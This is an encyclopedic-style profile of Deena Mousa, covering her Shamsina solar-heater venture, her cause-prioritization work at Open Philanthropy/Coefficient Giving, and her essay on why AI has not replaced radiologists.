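# Deena Mousa: career, research at Open Philanthropy, and writing on AI and work

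## Education, earlier work and posts at Open Philanthropy

Deena Mousa is a researcher and grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. She is also a freelance journalist who has written for *The Economist*, *Scientific American* and *National Geographic*, and is best known for a September 2025 essay in the magazine *Works in Progress* on why artificial intelligence had not replaced radiologists. At Coefficient Giving she works on cause prioritization, research that compares whole problem areas to decide where a funder's next dollar would do the most good. Mousa remarked in the funder's *Day in the Life* (2026), a profile of her working day, that the term often puzzles people who hear it for the first time.

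### The funder and its two names

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective charities in global health, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The partnership became a separate organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, and by November 2025 the organization had helped them give over $4 billion.

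Mousa works on the organization's global health and wellbeing side. Its two other broad areas are animal welfare and the consequences of AI development. In *What Makes a Dollar Matter?*, a Dimagi podcast interview, Mousa described four kinds of health and wellbeing grants. The organization funds direct health programs in low- and middle-income countries, such as mosquito nets, vaccines and vitamin supplements. It funds research on diseases that mainly affect people for whom the market does not develop treatments. It supports policy work on economic growth, lead exposure, air quality and the allocation of foreign aid. It also funds work in rich countries on reforming housing and removing other obstacles to scientific and technological progress.

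Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It chose the name because a coefficient multiplies whatever is next to it, according to its press release (Coefficient Giving, 2025). For most of its history the organization had worked with one main donor, Good Ventures, and it now wanted to advise many. It reported directing over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 before the announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It turned its program areas into funds that several donors can pay into, and it invited inquiries from anyone looking to give more than $250,000 a year. Its mission did not change, and Good Ventures remained its main funder.

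The sums have grown much larger since then. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced funding that brings the commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028, roughly what Open Philanthropy had directed to all causes in the decade before it was renamed.

### Yale and Shamsina

Mousa holds a BA in ethics, politics and economics from Yale University. She was in the class of 2020, according to YRIS's *Yale Student heads Clean Energy Start-up in Egypt*, an article in a Yale student journal. She was also a Global Health Scholar at Yale, according to the World Economic Forum's author page *Deena Mousa*, which dates from her student days. She told Dimagi that she was interested at the time in how countries and communities end up on such different paths, with some places still carrying a heavy burden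 of diseases that others had eradicated, and some economies growing very fast while others barely grew.

Mousa writes a lot about labor markets and growth, but her published biographies list no graduate degree in economics or any other subject, only the BA.

Mousa's first practical work in development was Shamsina (Arabic for "our sun"), which she started with her sister Sarah in 2015, before finishing university. It makes solar water heaters for poor households in Egypt. The sisters had volunteered in poor districts of Cairo, where families heated water with kerosene lamps, gas tanks or makeshift fires. Deena Mousa told YRIS that local public hospitals reported many burns and some deaths from the lamps, and she compared the fumes to smoking two packs of cigarettes. The sisters said nearly half of Egyptians had no modern water heater.

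Cold water flows from a storage tank into the heater's insulated panel, where the sun heats it, and then returns to the tank. In *Shamsina*, a profile by the United Nations Development Programme, Deena Mousa explained that the design uses the sun's heat directly instead of photovoltaic cells because a thermal panel costs less, so more of the intended families could afford one. The legs adjust to uneven roofs, and the glass keeps out sand and dust. Local workers built the heaters from materials they could buy nearby, because the sisters also wanted the enterprise to create jobs in the districts it served.

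In MIT Solve's *Shamsina*, an application to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology program for social ventures, the founders reported 15 installed heaters. Some were in community centers, so together they reached about 250 people a day. The founders hoped to reach 1,000 people within a year and 20,000 within five. The UNDP profile lists 25 heaters and still describes the project as a pilot. By 2018, the International Finance Corporation (the World Bank's private-sector arm) and the World Economic Forum had named Shamsina a top 100 start-up.

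Accounts differ on who founded it. YRIS called Deena Mousa the founder and head, while *Sarah Mousa*, a page from Synergos, a network that supports social entrepreneurs, credits Sarah alone. The UNDP profile, the MIT application and Afrik21's *EGYPT* all credit both, so "co-founder" is the safest description. According to the application, Sarah brought research and strategy, Deena ran outreach to communities around the country, and a third executive, Ahmed Batran, led the engineering.

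Shamsina continued after Deena Mousa's student years. Harvard University's innovation lab began incubating the start-up in January 2020, and the team went on to develop a third version of the heater. Sarah Mousa was chief executive when Africanews visited a household that qualified for a subsidized heater for its report *Egypt* (2023). No biography gives the date when Deena Mousa stopped working on the project.

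In a long podcast interview, *Deena Mousa* (Yeoh, 2026), Mousa said she learned from Shamsina how hard it is to get something done on the ground. She said that unforeseeable problems always come up and the work takes longer than planned. The MIT application gives specific examples. Sharp price swings made raw materials unpredictable, and inflation left customers with less to spend. Some communities were at times in conflict with the authorities. The founders put their heater's price at under a third of that of the cheapest one on the Egyptian market, but households still needed local charities to cover part of the cost. Mousa told Yeoh that now that she gives out grants, this experience helps her understand what people who run projects go through.

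### McKinsey

After Yale, Mousa joined the management consultancy McKinsey & Company, where she worked mainly for clients in the life sciences and public health. According to the Roots of Progress Institute's *Deena Mousa*, the most specific account, she advised public health agencies on their response to COVID-19, as well as pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms. The biographies don't give dates for the job, but if she graduated with her class in 2020, it can have lasted at most about three and a half years, since she started at Open Philanthropy in January 2024.

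She told Dimagi that she chose consulting for two reasons. She wanted to learn a broad set of analytical tools, and she wanted to look inside many organizations. The second reason followed from the question that had occupied her at Yale, as she suspected that small differences in how organizations are set up can lead to very different results over a long time. She learned partly about strategy and partly about the everyday difficulty of carrying out a plan, even when everyone knows what to do. She said that people who look at a problem from a high level tend to underestimate that difficulty.

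Mousa's opinion of consulting improved while she worked in it. She told Yeoh that she had started out half wondering whether large companies hire consultants only to manage risk, as critics often say, and that the fees had seemed shocking. But she said the consulting teams were closely integrated with their clients and became almost essential to them over time, across industries and for clients large and small. She came out "a little bit less cynical" and guessed that most people become more cynical. This is an insider's impression, and she gave no case or figure to support it. Clients can also come to depend on consultants without getting their money's worth.

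### Posts since January 2024

Mousa told Dimagi that she was drawn to Open Philanthropy by the discovery that doing good follows a power law, meaning that a few opportunities do vastly more good per dollar than the rest. If that is right, choosing what to fund matters more than almost anything that happens afterwards, and the tools of economics and consulting ought to help with that choice. She thought few people had used them this way.

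Mousa does not describe herself as a strict utilitarian, someone who judges actions only by the total wellbeing they produce. Yeoh asked whether her thinking had changed after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. He had been a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Mousa answered that much of the fallout came before she took the job and that she had watched it from outside. She said her outlook was already more mixed than that of Bankman-Fried or a pure effective altruist. As an example, she had said earlier in the interview that a philanthropic funder may aim to maximize impact, but an elected government dividing up a health budget also has to consider what its citizens believe is fair.

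Her job title has changed often, and the organization has not announced every change. The sources for her titles are two undated staff pages (Open Philanthropy's *Deena Mousa* and Coefficient Giving's *Deena Mousa*), the working-day profile of May 2026, and newsletters from Open Philanthropy (2025) and Coefficient Giving (December 2025 and January 2026).

| Date | Title | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Chief of staff, Global Health and Wellbeing | Staff page, Coefficient Giving |
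| Undated, before the renaming | Interim lead researcher, Cause Prioritization | Staff page, Open Philanthropy |
| 6 November 2025 | Lead researcher | Newsletter, Open Philanthropy |
| December 2025 | Strategy fellow | Newsletter, Coefficient Giving |
| 29 January 2026 | Strategy fellow | Newsletter, Coefficient Giving |
| 15 May 2026 | Program officer | Profile, Coefficient Giving |

As chief of staff, Mousa saw how all the programs in her area set their strategies and how the organization made its larger decisions. She also took on research projects and made some exploratory grants, so the later move into research felt natural to her. The move has no published date, but in the interview Yeoh released on 2 January 2026, she said she had started the past year on antimicrobial resistance and ended it on AI, which suggests she was working mainly on research by early 2025.

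"Interim lead researcher" and "lead researcher" are probably the same post. Open Philanthropy's November 2025 newsletter omits "interim", but Mousa's biography on the later staff page includes it again. James Snowden, a program director, oversees Cause Prioritization, according to Coefficient Giving's *James Snowden*, though Mousa's title is easy to mistake for head of the team.

Sources also differ on Mousa's current title. The staff page under the organization's new name lists her as "strategy fellow", while the May 2026 profile lists her as "program officer". The profile is dated, and the newsletters used "strategy fellow" only up to January, so she most likely became a program officer between 29 January and 15 May 2026. No newer title has appeared. VoxDev's *Deena Mousa*, the author page for a series of interviews on AI and development that she worked on in early 2026, describes her only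 as "researcher and grantmaker".

In a 2026 hiring notice, Coefficient Giving described the team as having three parts: one for new programs, one for incubation, and one that evaluates the organization's own results. Mousa manages the incubation portfolio of grants on topics outside the existing programs, with the aim of turning some of those topics into programs. In May 2026 the team was most interested in education in poorer countries and in using AI to improve health and incomes there. It made smaller grants for eye care, migration and research that could guide later grants. Mousa also takes on occasional one-off projects, such as studying whether the organization should spend more on finding new uses for generic drugs.

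### The Roots of Progress fellowship

In 2026 Mousa also joined the Blog-Building Intensive, a writing fellowship run by the Roots of Progress Institute, an American nonprofit that supports writers on scientific, technological and economic progress. The institute chose 42 fellows from nearly 400 applicants, according to its *Meet the 2026 Blog-Building Intensive Fellows* (2026). The other fellows included scientists, economists, former diplomats and people who build chips. Mousa's entry describes her as leading Coefficient Giving's grantmaking at the intersection of AI, global health and economic growth.

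Her project for the fellowship is "Unpacking AI's global impacts". She plans to examine how AI could affect everything from medical diagnosis to export-led growth, in which poor countries get richer by selling goods and services abroad, and how the world should respond. The essays on her Roots of Progress Institute page include one on what poor countries will still be able to sell once AI is widespread. The subject overlaps heavily with the grants she makes, but she was already writing about AI before she made them. *Deena Mousa*, her author page at the science magazine Nautilus, begins with an article on why people are biased against art made by AI, dated 22 December 2023, shortly before she started at Open Philanthropy.

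## How Mousa's team decides what to fund

Donors often choose a cause because of a personal connection, such as their old university or a friend's disease. Mousa told Dimagi that her organization starts with no such commitment. She estimated that it had looked into hundreds of problem areas and chosen a few. Comparing them requires a common measure for results as different as a child surviving malaria and a farmer earning more.

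### Two goals and one unit

The team counts two kinds of benefit: more years of healthy life and percentage gains in income. Mousa acknowledged to Dimagi that other funders aim directly at education, gender equality or a sense of agency. She argues for leaving these out because people who are healthy and have enough money can usually get many of the other things they value. Plant (2022) noted in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework* that this approach is narrow in practice, with just two outcomes to weigh against each other. The team values a grant for more housing or faster science only for the health or income gains it expects the grant to produce.

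The measure for health is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024), Oehlsen, writing as the funder's managing director, explains how DALYs are counted. Dying ten years early counts as ten DALYs. For an illness, researchers multiply its length by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (death). They derive the weights from surveys of the general public. Chickenpox has a weight of 0.006 and severe malaria 0.113. Ten years with a condition weighted at 0.1 count as one DALY.

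For income, the team assumes that a 1 percent raise does the same amount of good for anyone, rich or poor. Its unit is the benefit of giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year, roughly American GDP per person when the funder adopted the framework. Oehlsen gives the general formula:

value = 50,000 × people × ln(1 + percentage gain) × years

Doubling one person's income for a year is worth 50,000 × ln 2, or about 35,000 units, whatever the starting income. A dollar given to someone living on $500 a year is worth about 100 units. The organization used to call these units "Open Philanthropy dollars" and now calls them "Coefficient Giving dollars". Mousa cautioned in her interview with Yeoh in *How Much is a Life Worth?* (2026) that they have no meaning outside the organization.

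The team still needs an exchange rate between a healthy year and these dollars, and it takes one from research on what people would give up for better health. Mousa described two kinds of study to Yeoh. In stated preference studies, researchers ask people directly, for instance how much they would pay for a drug that prevents a certain illness. In revealed preference studies, researchers look at choices people have already made, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay or buying a cheaper house near a source of pollution, and work backwards to the price those people put on a year of life. Mousa doesn't fully trust either kind, because people answering a survey may not know what they would do, and people who take a risky job may misjudge the risk. She uses the two together to find a figure that is roughly right.

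Most studies value a year of healthy life at between six months' and ten years' income, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*. For someone on the reference income, that is $25,000 to $500,000. Coefficient Giving uses about $100,000, the same value it gives to raising 200 people's incomes by 1 percent for a year. It had earlier used $50,000, according to a 2021 technical update from Open Philanthropy. Oehlsen suspected that even $100,000 was too low, but the funder kept it because most of its grants in this area already went to health, and a higher value would have shifted them further in that direction.

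In a series of social media posts about the surveys, Mousa (2025) gave the average stated value of a year of life as $24,000 in Denmark and about $67,000 in Japan. Denmark is the richer country, so ability to pay can't explain the gap. In *How much do people say they value a year of life?*, Mousa (2025) argued that funders should care about such differences because surveys may overvalue some health gains and undervalue others. The organization values a healthy year equally everywhere, so a year of life doesn't count for less in a poor country, as it would if the organization used each country's own willingness to pay.

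### Social return and the last dollar

Social return on investment is the value of a grant in these internal dollars divided by its cost in ordinary dollars. A hypothetical $1 million grant that averts 20,000 DALYs, valued at $100,000 each, produces $2 billion in value, or 2,000 times its cost. It spends $50 for each year of healthy life gained. At the older value of $50,000 per DALY, the same grant would return only 1,000 times its cost, so readers need to know the value per DALY to interpret a multiple.

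The organization makes a grant only if it expects the return to meet a minimum, which it calls the bar. The bar was roughly 1,100 to 1,200 in July 2022 and then rose to slightly over 2,000, according to *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*. The organization's *Cost-Effectiveness* page still lists about 2,000, but Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives the current bar as about 1,000, which means a healthy year for every $100. The invented grant would only just have met the old bar and is twice as good as the new one requires.

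Coefficient Giving lowered its funding bar in July 2026 mainly because it expects far more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and other donors. It would rather spend some of that money early, while good opportunities are easier to find, and give charities time to grow. The forecast depends on the price of very volatile assets, and the funder concedes that the money may never arrive. In September it looked for new areas that could absorb much larger sums. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it offers $200,000 to $10 million to people developing a new fund, and $10 million to $50 million or more to funds ready to operate at scale.

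A risky grant can still qualify if its expected return is high enough. A one-in-ten chance of a 30,000-fold return counts the same as a certain 3,000-fold one. In the organization's example, a team wants $350,000 to develop a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. The scanner helps only if it proves accurate and regulators use it and then get lead out of the paint on sale. The staff estimated the odds of each step and expected the project to cut the world's lead burden by 0.16 percent. That equals about 23,000 healthy years of life, a benefit worth some 6,500 times the project's cost.

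Mousa told Dimagi that her organization tries to set budgets so that the last dollar in every program earns the same social return. Otherwise, moving money to the program with the higher return would help more people at no extra cost. The rule works because returns usually fall as a program grows and uses up its best opportunities. Oehlsen illustrates the rule with malaria in sub-Saharan Africa, which killed 387,000 people under 20 in 2019, and cancer in rich countries, which killed about 7,420. A season of preventive malaria drugs costs $5 to $6.50 per child. A funder who wanted only to save children's lives would start with malaria and turn to cancer once the next dollar spent on cancer would save as many children.

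Mousa reasoned the same way when Yeoh asked how she would spend a hypothetical billion dollars. She said she would divide it among at least five or ten organizations, because any one of them might spend the first $100 million very well but would then move on to weaker projects.

Coefficient Giving follows this rule only approximately. By its own conversion, its new bar is about 4.5 in GiveWell's units, while GiveWell's bar was 6 in July 2026. GiveWell's weakest acceptable grant was about a third more cost-effective than Coefficient Giving's. The extra money for GiveWell was partly meant to close that gap.

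### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

The team uses three tests to choose problem areas, because nobody can calculate a return for an area before knowing what there is to fund. Importance is how many people a problem affects and how badly, neglectedness is how little money and attention it already gets, and tractability is whether a funder could make progress on it. Oehlsen regards the tests as rough stand-ins for cost-effectiveness where a direct estimate would be too hard or too error-prone.

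Lead poisoning does well on all of these tests. It causes the loss of about 22 million DALYs a year, and philanthropic spending on it comes to about 45 cents per DALY, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria or tuberculosis. Bangladesh provided evidence that the problem can be solved cheaply. Traders there had brightened turmeric with a lead compound. After researchers and the government tested market samples, pressed suppliers and imposed fines, the share of contaminated samples fell from 47 percent in 2019 to zero in 2021. Oehlsen calls tractability the hardest test, though, because many causes are neither clearly tractable nor clearly intractable. Mousa told Yeoh that the team therefore models a few grants it might make in an area and compares their returns with those of the rest of the portfolio.

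The program for economic growth in poorer countries qualified mainly because of its importance. Faster growth can raise incomes across a country's whole population, but Mousa told Dimagi that growth is very hard to get right and that the evidence on what works conflicts. She called the program a bet and was glad the organization had made it. Her reasoning fits social return calculations, in which a small chance of a huge gain can be worth more than a likely small gain. It is hard for outsiders to check, because a large enough potential gain can make almost any program look worth funding, and Mousa gave no estimate of this one's chance of success.

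The team did not approve a standalone program to improve basic statistics in poorer countries, which would have paid for better collection, checking and analysis of data. Mousa said that such work needs a clear user and a clear explanation of how the data would improve that user's decisions. Growth grants also depend on what officials do with advice, so the two ideas were perhaps closer in tractability than the team's decisions would imply. The team probably chose between them based on the size of the possible gain. Mousa added that new evidence can change a "no".

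Generic drug repurposing, which means testing off-patent drugs against diseases they were not developed for, was still under study in May 2026. The organization's science team had already made grants in the area and invited proposals for more. Mousa's main doubt about spending more, according to Coefficient Giving, was tractability, because so many old drugs are plausibly worth investigating that extra money might pay for testing only a small share of them. She was also considering what else the same money could do.

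### From a two-day check to a first grant

The team keeps a long list of possible causes and returns to it regularly. When one looks promising, a researcher may spend two days on the doubt most likely to rule it out. Mousa gave Yeoh the example of a problem that seems important and neglected but may have no solutions. The researcher looks only for solutions, and if there are none, the team has spent two days on the problem instead of several weeks.

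A cause that survives gets a shallow investigation of two to three weeks. The team may then study one remaining question in depth or start making exploratory grants. When the evidence is a few studies that show only correlation, the team may pay for better research before considering a full program. It may also give small sums to several organizations with different approaches and see which does best. Mousa told Dimagi that making these early grants forces staff to talk to many possible grantees and learn what running a program in the area would be like.

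The return on an exploratory grant often includes the value of information, meaning the good that comes from better decisions later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $200,000 study has a one-in-ten chance of leading the funder to move $20 million from grants that return 1,000 times their cost to grants that return 1,500 times. The move would add $10 billion in internal dollars, so the study's expected return is $1 billion, or 5,000 times its cost. A study that helps no patient can therefore clear the bar, but the estimate depends heavily on a guess about how likely the funder is to change its mind.

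For an individual grant, Mousa first calls the applicant, then reads the research and speaks to experts. She sometimes asks an expert to make the best case against the project. Other questions are more specific, such as whether the effects of early childhood education last, or what a certain country does with health money left unspent at the end of the year. She then roughly calculates the return. Applicants don't have to do this themselves, she told Yeoh, though it helps if they can explain why their approach should beat the alternatives.

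Little of Mousa's own work at these stages is public. The team publishes some of its studies, such as a shallow investigation of hepatitis D by her colleague Douglas Chukwu Junior, which Coefficient Giving announced in December 2025. No research report or grant write-up under Mousa's name has turned up. The closest is a call for funding proposals in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (Mousa, 2026). Her studies of antimicrobial resistance and of the data program are known only from interviews. Her journalism covers similar topics, including airborne sensors that could detect viruses before an outbreak, research towards a universal snakebite antivenom, and the effects of city noise on health.

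### Systems and governments

Jonathan Jackson, who runs Dimagi and supports this kind of giving, raised a common criticism with Mousa. Funders who rank causes by impact per dollar tend to pick narrow problems, because a failing system may matter more but offer no obvious place to start. Yeoh went further, arguing that the end of slavery, women's rights and disability rights came from changes to whole systems, which storytelling helped bring about.

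Mousa answered Yeoh by pointing to work on health systems. In 2025 she and her colleagues had looked at how to help the governments of poorer countries divide up their health budgets better and spend the money before the year ends. She thought both were more urgent because foreign aid was shrinking. The organization also funds campaigns for looser housing and immigration rules, as well as bed nets and vaccines. That is a better answer to Jackson than to Yeoh. A useful estimate of the return on the first anti-slavery pamphlets is hard to imagine, and Mousa did not suggest one.

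Her comments on USAID, the American government's aid agency, give the criticism some support. She thought even a heavy-handed reform of the agency could have done good, but judged the actual cuts harmful on balance. USAID had paid for basic infrastructure that philanthropic projects built on, and in some places nobody is well placed to replace it. This suggests that a narrow program can look cheap partly because someone else pays for the infrastructure it relies on.

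Yeoh also asked whether a government should choose this way. By his rough figures, treating a person with diabetes in Britain might cost £20,000 to £30,000 per healthy year, while care for a premature baby costs hundreds of thousands. Comparing costs alone would always favor the person with diabetes, but the British public, when asked, wants the baby to have a chance. Mousa would not say what a government should do, except that an elected one must also weigh what its citizens think is fair. This limits the advice her team can give when it helps health ministries spend more cost-effectively, because by her argument a ministry could have good reason to reject the option that costs least per healthy year.

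### Pain

Mousa has written about pain itself as well as the problem it poses for the DALY. She told Yeoh she had been surprised by how poorly scientists understand it. Pain can be far greater or smaller than the injury behind it. In her posts, she noted that chronic pain has become more common among Americans for reasons that are not entirely clear, and that nobody fully knows why some people feel pain in a missing limb and others don't.

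DALYs pose a problem for funders because they count a 0.1 drop in disability weight the same for a person with a mild ache as for one in agony. In June 2025 Mousa raised this issue with the QALY (quality-adjusted life year), a closely related measure that counts healthy years gained instead of lost. She pointed out that funders accept that an extra dollar matters more to someone who has less, and suggested that health gains may likewise matter more to the sickest.

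Some survey evidence supports her. Mousa told Yeoh about a Japanese study in which people would pay more to avoid the same additional pain when the illness was more serious. She was probably referring to *WTP for a QALY and health states* (Shiroiwa, Igarashi and colleagues, 2013), a survey of what people would pay for one more QALY in eight states of health. According to Healthcare Economist's *Is the value of a QALY constant?* (2021), a later study by Nielsen, Gyrd-Hansen and Kjær also found that people valued a gain of the same size more highly when it started from a worse state. The result held under stricter rules about whose answers to include.

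Mousa agreed with Yeoh that the DALY is blunt here, but she did not propose to replace it. People differ in how they would weigh severe pain against mild pain, and she thought a separate curve for each disease would be prohibitively hard to apply. Her team instead compares a doubtful figure with the ones it has used before. If the burden assigned to cluster headaches looks odd, staff compare it with the burden of other very painful diseases and ask whether the difference makes sense. This can catch a figure that is out of line with the rest, but not an error that affects all of them, such as a scale that undercounts severe pain in general.

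In October 2025 Mousa reported for *MIT Technology Review* on companies that use AI to measure pain from facial movements, heart rate and skin temperature. The article's opening, reprinted in OODA Loop's *AI is changing how we quantify pain*, describes Orchard Care Homes, a chain of 23 dementia-care homes in northern England. Nurses there used the Abbey Pain Scale, an observation form for patients who cannot describe their pain. Cheryl Baird, then the chain's director of quality, called it "a tick-box exercise". The form does not always distinguish pain from other distress, so staff mistook residents' agitation for behavioral problems and often gave them sedatives, leaving the pain untreated.

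In January 2021 the chain began a trial of PainChek, a phone app that scans a resident's face for tiny muscle movements and produces a pain score. Within weeks the pilot unit had fewer prescriptions and calmer corridors, according to the longer extract reposted by FPSA, a food-industry trade association. The result is encouraging but comes from one unit, and Baird was describing a system her own employer had adopted. The app also relies on a checklist that carers fill in, so their judgment still affects the score. More reliable scores could improve the data behind disability weights, but Mousa's team would still have to decide how much more an hour of severe pain should count than an hour of mild pain.

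## How Mousa came to write about AI and jobs

Mousa took up freelance journalism largely to make herself look into things that puzzled her. She told Yeoh that when she reads something that seems contradictory or unexplained, she can now interview several people about it, and if their answers suggest a story, she pitches it to an editor. She usually finishes her interviews before writing, drafts the whole piece at once, and leaves it for about a day before editing. She sets aside weekend mornings for this but gets the most done late at night.

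For her writing, as in her grantmaking, Mousa questions people who disagree with each other. In Coefficient Giving's profile, she called writing "a form of thinking" because explaining something to a general reader helps her work out what she believes.

*This African lake may literally explode* (Mousa, 2024), written for *National Geographic*, is an early example. Lake Kivu, between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, holds huge amounts of dissolved carbon dioxide and methane, and an eruption could suffocate people along a shore where millions live. Rwanda's government has allowed the company KivuWatt to extract the methane to generate electricity. Sergei Katsev, who studies lakes, told Mousa that KivuWatt returns the used water at too shallow a depth, so it sinks through the layer that holds the gas down and stirs the lake. Martin Schmid, a Swiss researcher, thought the method was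 safe at its current scale. Mousa also noted that a third expert, who warned against expansion, was raising money for an extraction project of his own.

Her *Nautilus* author page lists four articles and credits her with work for *The Christian Science Monitor*, *Business Insider* and the *Observer*. *The Economist* rarely names its writers, but Mousa said in the profile that she had written for it about how poorly language models perform in languages with little training data. Her description matches a March 2026 article whose title appears in HIFA's *Top AI models underperform in languages other than English* (2026), a post on a health information forum. She also discussed the piece on the magazine's podcast, *The Intelligence*.

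| Date | Outlet | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | *Nautilus* | We're Biased Against AI-Made Art |
| 18 January 2024 | *National Geographic* | This African lake may literally explode |
| 13 March 2024 | *Nautilus* | Why We Search for Silver Linings |
| 6 September 2024 | *Nautilus* | Our Memories Are Stored in Triplicate |
| 17 January 2025 | *Nautilus* | The Evolution of a Mimic |
| 25 September 2025 | *Works in Progress* | AI isn't replacing radiologists |
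| October 2025 | *MIT Technology Review* | AI is changing how we quantify pain |
| 18 March 2026 | *The Economist* | Top AI models underperform in languages other than English |

Mousa also writes a free monthly newsletter, *Under Development*, about economic development and new technology. The newsletter directory Reletter lists 17 issues. One supported a campaign for GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in extreme poverty, and several others were about radiologists.

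### An old forecast about radiologists

Mousa told Dimagi that the predictions she was reading in 2025 about AI and the labor market reminded her of a very similar conversation about radiologists some ten years earlier. That forecast had seemed convincing because radiologists apparently spent their days in a dark room looking for patterns in digital images, which machines do well. But she had recently had a scan, and a radiologist had still signed the report. She wanted to know why the forecast had failed and whether the same reasons applied to the new predictions.

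The best-known version came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, and compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. *Should I have become a radiologist?*, an October 2025 talk by the radiologist Kawthalkar, includes a longer quotation in which Hinton said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. On some tests, it did so well ahead of schedule. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

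*Works in Progress* published Mousa's answer, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, on 25 September 2025, according to a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, *Why is AI not replacing the demand for radiologists' services?* Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* summarized the article for a technology audience, and the newsletter Understanding AI reprinted it in full. The magazine version had a new title, *The algorithm will see you now*, which Mousa used again for a post in her own newsletter. The audio edition is called *The algorithm will see you now, Out Loud*. Mousa continued the argument in "When automation means more human workers".

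The essay begins with the American job market for radiologists in 2025. Training programs in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places, 4 percent more than the year before, and vacancy rates were the highest ever. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015, though much of that increase was inflation. By then the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology.

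Mousa gave three reasons for this. Models do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, the standardized tests developers use to score them. Regulators and insurers resist letting a model read scans without a doctor. Finally, reading scans is less than half of a radiologist's job, and demand for scans grows as they get cheaper. Some radiologists who commented at Works in Progress found the account accurate, and one who had taught at the University of California, Los Angeles disputed only one point, about the history of demand.

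### Benchmarks and hospitals

Most of the cleared models detect one finding in one kind of image, such as lung nodules on a chest scan. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a small part of a day's work. About 60 percent of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of American scans.

A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a new hospital tries it. Mousa gave Dimagi an example of how this happens. One of a hospital's two scanners is in a unit for very sick patients, and its images have a slightly different tint. During training, the model learns to associate the tint with serious illness, which improves its predictions only at that hospital. Testing at several hospitals would expose the problem, but 38 percent of the 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites were tested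 at only one.

The choice of images also makes benchmarks easier than real work. Developers tend to keep cases on which two or three experts agree and drop blurry, dark or badly angled pictures, so the models train mostly on cases doctors already find easy. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

Mousa's most detailed evidence comes from mammography, where doctors have used computer aids since the 1990s. The software marked suspicious spots on breast X-rays, and radiologists did better with it in early trials. The FDA approved it in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying for it in 2001, and radiologists got $7 more for each screening they read with it. By 2010 they used it on about 74 percent of the country's mammograms.

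Researchers then studied 430,000 screenings that 200,000 women had at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors did 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer. Other researchers combined many studies to compare the software with a second human reader. The software led doctors to call back 10 percent more patients without finding more cancers, while a second reader found more cancers with slightly fewer callbacks. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

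Part of the trouble was how doctors used the software. In a 2004 experiment, 20 specialists read mammograms with computer prompts and a second group read the same films without them. The specialists with prompts found barely half of the cancers, while those without found 68 percent. The difference was largest for cancers the software had missed, which suggests that doctors took a lack of prompts to mean the film showed no cancer.

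This is good evidence that software can perform worse in a clinic than on a benchmark, but weaker evidence about today's models, because engineers had programmed the old software by hand to look for particular features. One *Works in Progress* reader, who had worked on newer mammography software, agreed that most products were poor and that developers validated them on about 300 hand-picked cases. But the same reader described a 15-site trial in which their own system halved radiologists' workload and found more cancers. The reader wrote that clinics still resisted it because the extra cancers showed what their doctors had missed. That is a developer's account of their own product, but if it is right, the obstacle at those clinics was no longer technical.

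Another reader objected that Mousa had focused on narrow models. The reader expected general-purpose models to work better in unfamiliar hospitals and to combine scans with lab results and patient history. Mousa accepts that such models may do more of the job. This premise is the most vulnerable of her three to technical progress, and general-purpose models have improved greatly since she wrote.

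### Regulators and insurers

Even an AI model that reads scans well needs permission to work without a doctor. The FDA requires more of this software than of software that assists a doctor. Developers of assistive software only have to match a product already on the market. Developers of autonomous software must also show that it will reject any scan it can't handle, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. Developers must also seek new approval after retraining a model, so the products on sale tend to lag behind the best technology.

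Mousa's main example of an autonomous product is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It is limited to adults not already diagnosed with that damage, needs two sharp photographs, and must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the images are poor. One reader pointed out that this is ophthalmology, not radiology. The example shows what the FDA asks for, but it gives little evidence of how close radiology is to having such products.

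Insurers have their own reasons to hesitate. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. A faulty model can make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, so the claims may all arrive together, whereas one doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients. Many contracts now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion" clause. The maker of IDx-DR avoids this problem by promising to pay for damage itself if a clinic follows the label's instructions. Mousa told Dimagi that the caution of regulators and insurers is partly institutional habit but also quite rational.

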